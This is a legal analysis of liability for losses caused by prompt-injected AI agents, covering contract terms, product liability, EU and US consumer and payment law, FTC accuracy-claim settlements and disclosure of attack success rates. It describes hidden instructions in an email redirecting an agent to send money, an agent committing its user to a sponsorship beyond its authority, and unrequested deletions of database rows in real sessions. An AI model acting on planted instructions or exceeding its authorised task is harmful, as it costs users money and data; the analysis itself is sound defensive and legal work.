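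Amazon sued Perplexity because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity did not. The court wrote that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the law firm ZwillGen.

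This ruling would be weak support for a vendor's argument that the user also sent the $5,000, because the court was interpreting anti-hacking law and Amazon's customers had asked the agent to shop. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the ruling lifted a preliminary order and sent the case back to the lower court. Calling the agent a tool could even help the user, since companies can be liable for defective tools they make.

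### What consumer law allows these terms to do

US courts usually enforce liability caps. But in California, where all four companies are based, a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. It generally cannot escape liability for gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care) either. A court may also refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable if the customer had no real chance to negotiate it and it is unreasonably one-sided. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that disclaimers placing all responsibility on users could be challenged as unconscionable.

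If the vendor was only careless, a court would probably enforce the liability cap. Publishing the 1% rate could help the vendor against a charge of gross negligence, because a company that measures and discloses a risk looks careful. It would look much less careful if it had chosen a default setting after its tests had shown that setting to be far more dangerous than the alternatives.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, also limits what vendors can put in a contract. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an agent can probably bind its user to a purchase she never reviewed, but she may be able to undo it if she had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. A vendor cannot remove this right through its terms.

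The right would not recover $5,000 from a thief who has disappeared. It might help if the hijacked agent had ordered a television from a real shop, but even then it does not clearly fit, because the Act refers to an error a person makes while dealing with someone else's automated system, and here her own system went wrong.

EU law is stricter about standard terms. Under a 1993 directive, a term the consumer did not negotiate does not bind her if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her disadvantage. A 2019 directive also requires digital content and services to be as secure as consumers can reasonably expect. A vendor can offer less only if it specifically tells the consumer about the shortfall and she "expressly and separately" accepts it when she makes the contract.

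A percentage on a help page would not meet that condition, even if she had read it. The vendor's better argument is that there is no shortfall, because no agent on the market is immune to prompt injection and consumers cannot reasonably expect one to be. If the user won this point, she could ask the vendor to fix the service, reduce the price or end the contract. National law would determine whether she could also recover the $5,000.

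A UK rule fits the photographs better. If a trader supplies digital content that damages a consumer's other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the trader must repair it or pay compensation. The vendor could argue that an agent running in the cloud is a service rather than digital content.

### Whether an AI agent is a product

Product liability lets an injured person bring a claim against the maker that does not depend on a contract between them. The leading summary of the US rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but do not have to. Under the Restatement, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat a claim for physical injury, but claims for lost money do not have this protection.

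The user would first have to show that the agent is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe the traditional view that software is not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts the company's argument that the chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument and let the design-defect claim proceed.

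The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places the ruling in a wider trend of courts looking at how a system functions and applying the same reasoning to social media and chatbots.

The ruling is only one trial judge's decision at an early stage. Scenarica's *the warning label* points out that the case settled before an appeals court could review it. Other plaintiffs have since brought similar claims against OpenAI, including failure to warn. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December 2026 that families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

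A hijacked agent would probably fit the *Garcia* distinction better than Character.AI did. The user would be complaining about what the agent did with her bank account or files, so the vendor would struggle to argue that she is suing over ideas.

The economic loss rule is a larger obstacle. US product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. Courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law, where the vendor's cap applies, and the stolen $5,000 would probably be treated as such a loss. The photographs are more like damaged property, but US courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property, mostly in insurance disputes. The user might therefore have a stronger product liability claim for the photographs, which have no market value, than for the money.

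### Whether "1%" is an adequate warning

Under product liability law, sellers can be liable for failing to warn adequately of a foreseeable risk. Courts consider whether ordinary users are likely to notice a warning and whether it tells them what could happen, how serious the harm could be and how to avoid it.

By that standard, "1% of test attacks succeed" is a poor warning, because the user could not learn from it that an attack might arrive in an ordinary email, that the agent might empty her account, or what she should do differently.

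The rest of the help page could protect the vendor from liability. Anthropic publishes its rate alongside an example of stolen bank statements and advice against financial uses. If she ignored that advice and lost $5,000, her failure-to-warn claim would be weak. Her claim over the deleted photographs would be stronger, because Anthropic lists leaked data as a possible result of a successful attack but does not mention deleted files. Google gives no percentage, but its description of several possible attacks, such as private information posted on a public website, is probably a better legal warning than a 1% rate alone.

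Praise for a product can weaken the warnings that come with it. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find that a drug company's heavy promotion had cancelled out its printed warnings. Anthropic reports its current rate directly after praising its model's robustness, and a lawyer could argue that readers took the whole passage as reassurance. A false or outdated figure could lead to separate legal claims.

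Even if a warning was inadequate, the user generally has to show that a better one would have changed what she did, though some states presume this. Evidence that people overlook warnings would help the vendor on this point, because the user might have overlooked a better warning too. The same evidence would hurt the vendor in a design dispute, because a company that knows its users miss warnings has more reason to build protection into the product.

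### Why a warning does not excuse a bad design

A product's design is defective when the seller could have used a reasonable safer design but did not. Under the previous Restatement, from 1965, a product with a warning was not defective if it was safe for people who followed the warning. The 1998 version rejects this rule and requires sellers to design out a risk when they reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk.

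The Texas Supreme Court followed the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label on the tyre warning against it, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld the jury's finding of a design defect because there was evidence that a safer design for the tyre's inner edge was available.

The user would therefore need to identify a reasonable safer design, and vendors' publications could help her. Anthropic blocked financial sites during its 2025 pilot, so it evidently could have kept blocking them. Google tells users that Gemini may hand control back to them to complete a financial transaction. If the vendor offered a protection but left it off by default, the gap between its published rates with and without that protection would be strong evidence of a safer design.

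The vendor would reply that constant interruptions would make the agent much less useful, so a safer design is not always a reasonable one. Security experts doubt that anyone can eliminate prompt injection, so a rate above zero does not by itself prove a defect.

This is a good answer to a general complaint that the agent can be hijacked. It is less convincing when the complaint is about missing precautions that would have prevented her loss, such as asking before paying someone new or moving deleted files to a folder she could restore them from. A 1% average does not settle whether those precautions were reasonable.

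California and some other states also let a user argue that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. A published failure rate could lower those expectations if it were well known, but most ordinary consumers have probably never seen it.

Blaming the thief may not clear the vendor, because US courts often reject that argument when the crime is the very danger that made the product unsafe. The published 1% weakens the argument further, because it proves that the vendor foresaw attacks and knew that some would succeed. The vendor could not simply blame the agent either, at least in California. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that a state law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

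### Whether she accepted the risk

Assumption of risk is a defence against a claim by someone who knew of a specific danger, understood it and chose to face it anyway. The vendor would argue that the user accepted the risk by turning the agent on after reading the published rate. The user would answer that she knew some attacks succeed but not that the email her agent read contained one, so she never agreed to face that specific danger.

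Her answer seems stronger, unless the agent gave her a more specific warning. If it had paused, told her that the email appeared to contain hidden instructions and asked whether to continue, clicking "yes" would look much more like acceptance. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which the provider is responsible when an agent acts outside its task, and the account holder is responsible when she knowingly overrides a required warning. Reading a general failure rate would not count as overriding a warning.

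Many states now treat assumption of risk as part of comparative fault, which reduces compensation by the injured person's share of the blame. If a jury put 30% of the blame on an injured user, a $5,000 award would become $3,500. In many states, the user would get nothing if their share passed about half, and a few states still bar negligence claims by anyone even slightly at fault.

Under the Restatement, users are generally not at fault just for failing to discover a product's defect, but they could be at fault for using the agent for banking after the vendor advised against it. The advice about banking would therefore help the vendor more in court than the published 1% rate.

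Yao suggests that courts look for the point where the agent went beyond the task the user had authorised. In one of his cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao points out that Heyneman had authorised the agent to seek access to the event, but not to commit him to a major payment.

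By the same reasoning, a user who asks an agent to sort her email has not authorised a $5,000 transfer. Yao would use the interaction log as the main evidence, and in her case it should contain the attacker's message shortly before the payment. He compares an agent that drifts from its task with an employee who stops working to pursue his own business. The employer is usually not liable for what the employee does during that time. This is a scholar's proposal, and courts may not adopt it.

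Another proposal would make some users more liable for harm to other people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable without being at fault. A user who knew that her agent was dangerous would be responsible for harm it caused after she lost control of it. The paper accepts that if agents misbehave only at random, a user could hardly know that hers is dangerous.

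A user who reads a published attack success rate might be held to have known the risk. If her agent were hijacked and sent malicious emails to her friends, they could argue that she had read that 1% of attacks succeed and used the agent anyway. That result would be perverse, because people who read safety pages would face more liability than people who ignored them.

### The EU's new product rules

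The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. According to the directive's preamble, a product counts as newly released when a software update substantially changes it, so replacing the model behind an agent launched earlier could bring that agent under the new rules.

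A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public can expect, not by what a particular user read. They consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its labels and instructions, so they could take into account the 1% and the advice against banking. But according to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

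The vendor would argue that the public is not entitled to expect an agent that resists every attack. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's lower rate alone would not prove a defect. The directive sets no maximum attack success rate, so judges would have to decide what rate makes an agent defective.

Several other rules favour her. The vendor cannot limit its liability to her by contract, so the $120 cap would not apply to a claim under the directive. The attacker's part in the loss does not reduce what the vendor owes her, although her own fault can reduce or eliminate it. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which might include unpublished tests.

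By publishing the 1% figure, the vendor may also lose a defence. In most member states, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A vendor that had measured successful prompt injections could hardly argue that prompt injection in general was undiscoverable, though it might argue this about an entirely new technique.

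Even so, she could use the directive only to claim the cost of restoring the photographs. It covers the destruction of data that its owner does not use for professional purposes. If she had kept a free backup, she might have no loss to claim. The directive does not cover the $5,000, because its preamble excludes purely economic losses. It also does not cover privacy breaches in themselves, so a user whose agent leaked her medical records would have to rely on data protection law.

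### When the agent sends money

The user might have a better chance of recovering the $5,000 through her bank. In the US, Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. Her share of the loss is usually nothing, $50 or up to $500, depending on how the thief got access and how soon she reports it. It can be higher if she waits more than 60 days after the transfer appears on a statement to report it.

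Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a bank cannot increase a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. If a hijacked agent's transfer counts as unauthorised, she is not liable for more because she had read the published 1% attack success rate.

Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. If an attacker manipulated a consumer's software into making a transfer, she would argue that the attacker initiated it. The bank could answer that she initiated it herself, through a tool she had chosen to switch on.

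The bank might also rely on an exception. A consumer who gives another person her card or login is generally liable for that person's transfers, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop them. But if the agent is a tool, giving it her login is not giving the login to another person. The bank could argue that she gave it to the vendor, but the vendor did not decide to send the money. The user seems to have the stronger argument, since she never gave the thief any authority, but no court appears to have ruled on a hijacked agent. Credit cards have different rules, which limit the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50.

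Under the EU's 2015 payments directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on replacement rules in November 2025, but the 2015 directive still applies.

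The vendor's disclosures could matter more here than under Regulation E. A bank could argue that she ignored the vendor's advice and gave account access to software she knew attackers could hijack. She would answer that gross negligence requires serious carelessness, such as keeping a PIN with the card, and that using a popular product on its default settings is far less careless. The published 1% rate might even help her, because a reasonable person could take it to mean the risk is low, though the advice against banking would help the bank.

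EU banks must usually require two-factor approval linked to the amount and the recipient of an online payment. If a user approved a transfer in her banking app with both details on the screen, the bank would have a strong argument that she consented. If the bank did not require this approval, she generally bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

OpenAI tells users of dots to raise payment errors with their financial institution. A bank that had no part in testing or releasing the agent could therefore bear losses from the vendor's residual risk.

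### Businesses that offer agents to their customers

Suppose an online shop builds a customer service agent on a vendor's model. A hidden instruction makes the agent send a customer's $5,000 refund to a stranger, or delete the photographs she stored with the shop. She has never heard of the model or its 1% attack success rate, so publishing the rate cannot have shifted the risk to her. It may, however, have shifted some of the risk to the shop.

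In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim with no attacker involved, and the decision does not bind other courts. Still, a court would probably also reject a shop's attempt to blame its agent.

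The customer could argue that the shop was negligent. If the shop's staff had read that 1% of attacks succeed and still let the agent issue large refunds without approval, the published rate would be evidence against the shop. A vendor that publishes detailed rates may therefore give customers a reason to sue the businesses that use its product.

Detailed rates also protect the vendor better against a business than against a consumer. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn the eventual users by warning a knowledgeable business, if it can reasonably rely on that business to pass the warning on. A system card with rates by surface and number of attempts would be good evidence of such a warning, but it would not excuse a defective design.

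The contract gives the shop little protection. OpenAI's *Business terms* make a customer responsible for everything its own users do through its application. OpenAI promises to cover certain claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, but this promise would not cover a stolen refund. US courts are also generally more willing to enforce a liability cap against a business than against a consumer, so the shop would do well to negotiate compensation for successful attacks before it signs.

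Under the new EU directive, an individual can claim against both a company that sells a defective product under its own name and the maker of a defective component, such as the model. The shop could count as such a seller if it supplied the agent to customers as a product, but perhaps not if it only used the agent to run its own service. The shop could not use the directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim.

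The shop would also have less protection at the bank than a consumer would, because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. For many business transfers in the US, a bank can leave the loss with its customer if it followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. If a hijacked agent sent $5,000 from the shop's account, the shop might have to bear a loss that a bank would refund to a consumer.

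## When the published number binds the vendor

A vendor's published attack success rate is a factual claim about its product, so a regulator or competitor can challenge it as misleading. It is also evidence of what the vendor knew on a certain date, which can help an injured user in court.

### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

The closest precedent involves hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems sometimes generate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", which are the same rate. Four major Texas hospitals gave Pieces patient data.

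According to Healthcare Dive, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals. He announced a settlement on 18 September 2024.

Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independently checked outputs without a severe error to support "less than 1 in 100,000" with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. It would also have needed a clear definition of "severe", because a narrow definition lowers the rate without improving the software.

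For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric of this kind, it must either explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, and may not misrepresent how independent its reviewers are.

No court decided whether the rate was false. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate, and it paid nothing to settle. The agreement therefore shows what one state regulator wanted, but it doesn't establish what every vendor must do or stop Pieces from publishing a rate.

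### Two federal cases on accuracy claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive advertising. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and an honest mistake can still be deceptive.

When IntelliVision added spoofing protection to the facial recognition software it sold, it said the system would not recognise photos, screen images or videos of a known face, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision beefs up its face recognition tech with liveness detection*. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate support for its claim that such images couldn't fool the system. It also challenged IntelliVision's claims of zero racial or gender bias and of training on millions of faces.

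IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it can make claims about accuracy or spoofing only if competent and reliable testing supports them. Qualified people must do the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must also record the dates, methods and results, along with anything that "calls into question or contradicts" the results.

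Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was more than 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing accurately, while customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time.

Workado must now have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. The proposed order also required it to post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

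The commissioners approved the IntelliVision order 5–0 under a Democratic chair and the Workado order 3–0 under a Republican one. A change of government probably won't protect vendors that publish unsupported numbers.

### What a defensible rate needs

These settlements bind only the companies that signed them, but they are a good guide to what a vendor should publish with an attack success rate:

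| What to publish | Why the cases point to it | Example for a browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Pieces must explain how it calculates its metrics | 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios |
| Configuration | Workado's model did not suit the text its customers submitted | Opus 4.8 with auto mode on |
| Date | Workado's evidence must be timely | July 2026 |
| Limits | Pieces must disclose known limitations | New techniques may still work |
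| Contrary results | IntelliVision must keep evidence that contradicts its tests | Later attacks that beat the same safeguards |

Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't name the test or give its date. If its rate comes from the July browser test, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.37%, even if every attempt is treated as independent. "One of 1,290 attempts succeeded in July 2026" would be easier to defend than "less than 0.08%", which sounds like an upper limit on the risk.

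A regulator would find it easier to challenge the claim that Opus 4.8 is more robust than previous models than to challenge the rate published beside it, because Anthropic's system card contradicts that claim. The regulator would still need to show that the claim was likely to influence customers. Anthropic could fix the problem by editing one sentence.

### Claims of zero

"No attack succeeded in our test" describes a result, while "the system cannot be fooled" is a promise about every future attack. IntelliVision made the second kind of claim, which no finite test could have supported.

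Even a carefully worded report of a zero attack success rate can mislead if the test was weak. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the defences they tested, so a vendor would struggle to argue that experts accept a fixed list of old attacks as a reliable test. If a vendor reported zero on such a list without mentioning stronger attacks, its advertisement could be deceptive even though the statement was true.

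In its August announcement of the general release of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic came close to a promise when it wrote that it had tested the safeguards to ensure the product was "safe to use for browser-based work". The post is much easier to defend because Anthropic also gave the results of the harder test and warned that prompt injection remains "a moving target". "Safe to use" is harder to reconcile with the help page, which advises against using the product for financial, legal and medical work, all of which people do in a browser.

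On 22 October 2026, Anthropic updated its auto mode announcement, which reports zero successes in 720 attempts, to say that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. Anthropic sensibly noted that the data applied only to Claude Code, but did not mention Rehberger's attack on Claude Code in auto mode, which he had already published. IntelliVision would have had to keep this kind of contrary evidence on file, and customers deciding whether to accept the new default would have wanted to know about the attack.

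Anthropic was more careful with another number in the same post. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, wrote synthetic attacks on auto mode's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic told readers not to take 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. It could easily have added a similar caveat beside the zero.

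### Figures about a rival's product

When a vendor publishes a rival's attack success rate, the rival has a reason to check the work and the money to do it. In the US, the rival can sue under the Lanham Act over false or misleading advertising. If an advertisement claims that tests prove something, the rival can win by showing that the tests do not prove it.

Anthropic published its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% and 19.03%, with the set-up, date and main limits of the test. That is most of the information needed for a defence.

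The word "independent" is more open to challenge. Anthropic used it to describe the evaluation behind its headline result, and explained further down that it had commissioned the work. A paid tester can be independent in its methods, but many readers would take the word to mean that Anthropic had no part in arranging the test. "An outside company that we paid" would be clearer.

OpenAI has updated Codex since the test, so someone who reads the post in December may wrongly think the 5.83% describes the current product. Anthropic could put the test date in the same sentence as the figure instead of in a later paragraph and a footnote.

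EU law also requires comparative advertisements to compare verifiable features. OpenAI could hardly verify its rate without seeing the 72 scenarios, but publishing them would let every vendor train against them. Giving OpenAI confidential access would be a reasonable compromise.

### Published rates as evidence of knowledge

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. A vendor that has published a residual rate can hardly deny that it foresaw successful attacks, and US courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it.

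Anthropic's published attack success rate of 11.2% shows that it expected some attacks on its pilot to succeed, but not that it knew about the particular attack that harmed a user, or that a reasonable company would have done more to stop it. The test records could be much more damaging, because they might show that the same attack had worked in testing months earlier.

Data from real use can also be stronger evidence than a test rate. Anthropic used a model to review Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The review found severe actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Most sessions are never flagged, so these rates don't apply to ordinary sessions. But a customer who lost a database this way could cite them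 to show that Anthropic knew such actions happened in real use.

#### Testing without publishing

Withholding the rate would not necessarily protect a vendor. In a US lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers can usually demand relevant test records. If they found an unpublished rate of 11.2%, they would have the same proof that the vendor knew of the risk as if it had published the rate, and they could also accuse it of hiding the number.

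In California, a jury can add punitive damages when a company consciously disregards people's safety or deliberately conceals an important fact. Internal tests can lead to such an award, as they did in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford had learned from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel system was dangerously weak but sold the car anyway, and an appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. That case involved a death and terrible burns, so a jury would be less likely to award punitive damages against a vendor over a stolen $5,000.

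Not testing at all is a poor defence too, because negligence also covers risks that a company should have known about. Anthropic and OpenAI have published so much about prompt injection that no competitor could plausibly claim to be unaware of it.

### Lawsuits that quote a company's safety figures

No lawsuit seems to have cited a prompt injection rate yet, but at least one has used an AI company's other safety scores against it. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) lists their claims as defective design, inadequate warnings, negligence and deceptive business practices.

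In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, scored 100% on single-prompt tests of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI tested it in longer, more realistic conversations, the score fell to 73.5%, a failure rate of 26.5%. The parents argue that OpenAI "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" by testing single prompts while designing the product for long conversations.

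The 73.5% is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew when Adam died in April 2025, because OpenAI published the card that August. To show what OpenAI knew earlier, the parents cite a blog post from 26 August in which OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. OpenAI did not make clear in the post when it learned this, so the date is likely to be disputed.

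According to the complaint, OpenAI's documentation claims that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. The parents also use this favourable figure to argue that the company had the means to recognise the danger and step in. A vendor could face the same argument if it published an excellent rate for a safeguard that it left off by default.

Other plaintiffs have relied on broader statements. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother whose daughter died by suicide quotes OpenAI's description of itself as "increasingly cautious" in releasing models. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) covers a claim that OpenAI misrepresented how reliable ChatGPT's legal advice was. The plaintiffs still have to prove all of these allegations.

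The Raine complaint should worry vendors that publish careful tests. OpenAI produced the parents' 73.5% figure by running an old model on a better test. Anthropic did much the same when it retested Opus 4.5 and reported 16.7%, after earlier reporting 1.4%. Retesting was good practice, but a lawyer could present the two numbers as proof that the first test had hidden the danger.

### What the law requires vendors to disclose

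Five sets of rules in the EU, California and New York cover AI safety or software security. None of them expressly requires a vendor to publish a prompt injection rate for an ordinary consumer agent:

| Rules | Start | How far they reach prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Tested security levels for high-risk systems, given to the organisations that use them |
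| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 | Significant risks and exploited vulnerabilities, but no rate |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025, voluntary | Only where injection contributes to a severe, large-scale risk |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Only where it contributes to a catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |

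#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. It covers inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, though it does not name prompt injection. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level.

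An attack success rate would be a natural way to meet this duty, though the Act does not prescribe one. The information goes to the organisation using the system, such as an employer, not to the people the system assesses.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

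The recruiter's tool that scores CVs is probably high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job. A general browser agent is not high-risk just because attackers can hijack it, but an employer that adapted one to score CVs could take on the provider's duties. The employer would then need security figures that perhaps only the agent's vendor has, which would give the vendor a commercial reason to supply them.

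#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It should apply to a browser extension or desktop app, and to any remote processing by the vendor that the product needs to work. It may not cover an agent that people use only through a website.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment makes this requirement applicable. They must also tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. A warning against using an agent for banking would fit that duty better than an attack success rate.

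If a model's general tendency to obey planted instructions counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, no current agent could meet the requirement. A more workable reading separates this statistical weakness, which means that some unknown share of future attacks will succeed, from a specific vulnerability, which is an attack method that the vendor can describe, reproduce against a particular version and try to fix.

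A low rate can conceal a specific vulnerability. All the successful attacks behind Opus 5's 0.54% rate in the computer-use test without safeguards came from one test case, so the records may be evidence of a single flaw that Anthropic could repair rather than a small general weakness.

OpenAI's dots are a harder case because OpenAI launched them with vulnerabilities it knew about. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could effectively use under practical operating conditions. OpenAI could argue that the known attacks did not qualify because they usually took a lot of preparation, but a regulator might answer that criminals also prepare their attacks.

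Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that malicious actors are already exploiting, with an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. They must also inform affected users. A laboratory success rate or a researcher's demonstration on his own computer does not trigger these duties, but a real theft using a reproducible injection probably would.

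#### Rules for the most powerful models

The EU's code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and focuses on severe risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Developers that sign it send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce such risks. They must test whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaks, so the code is closer to requiring a jailbreak rate than an injection rate.

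California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident of certain kinds could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A hijacked agent that empties one bank account falls far below that threshold. Amendments brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, and it focuses on similar risks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days for most incidents.

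SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A prompt injection success rate would rarely count as a statement about catastrophic risk, but a developer that exaggerated its model's resistance to jailbreaks for biological weapons could well violate the ban.

### Whether the law encourages publication

For now, the law mostly regulates the statements vendors make and lets them stay silent. By mid-2026, Anthropic had published injection tests for four surfaces, OpenAI for one and Google for none, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. Regulators and plaintiffs therefore had more numbers to examine from Anthropic than from the other two. They had no injection rate from Google to challenge, though Google could still face legal trouble if its other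 statements were misleading without one.

Deceptive-claims law modestly deters a vendor that tests properly from publishing its attack success rates. The Pieces and Workado settlements allow numbers backed by good evidence, and the details they call for would also make the rates more useful to buyers. Fear of lawsuits is probably a stronger deterrent, because plaintiffs can cite even an accurate and carefully explained rate in a complaint.

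From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to assess security risks, test their products regularly and keep technical documentation that authorities can demand. Once those records exist, withholding the attack success rate from customers should do less to protect a vendor in court.

Lawmakers could go further by adapting the good-faith exception in SB 53. The law could protect a vendor from deceptive-advertising penalties for an honest error in the rate if the vendor had published its test, configuration, date and known limits, and corrected them when they changed. Injured users should still be able to use the figure as evidence. Otherwise, a vendor could publish a poor rate to protect itself from claims about a product it should have fixed.

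## Who gains, who loses and who is blamed when a rate is published

The law lets most vendors withhold their attack success rates, but buyers may draw their own conclusions from the silence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers will reveal even mediocre news about a product if buyers are suspicious enough. In Milgrom's model, from *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

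### Why all but the worst vendor should publish

Suppose five vendors sell similar agents with residual rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each vendor knows its own rate and can publish it for free, in a form that buyers can check. Buyers know the five rates but not which vendor has which, and they pay less for an agent the higher they expect its rate to be. They expect a silent vendor to have the average rate of all the silent vendors:

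| Vendors still silent | Rate buyers expect from them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | The 2% and 4% vendors |
| 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | The 6% vendor |
| 8%, 10% | 9% | The 8% vendor |
| 10% | 10% | Nobody |

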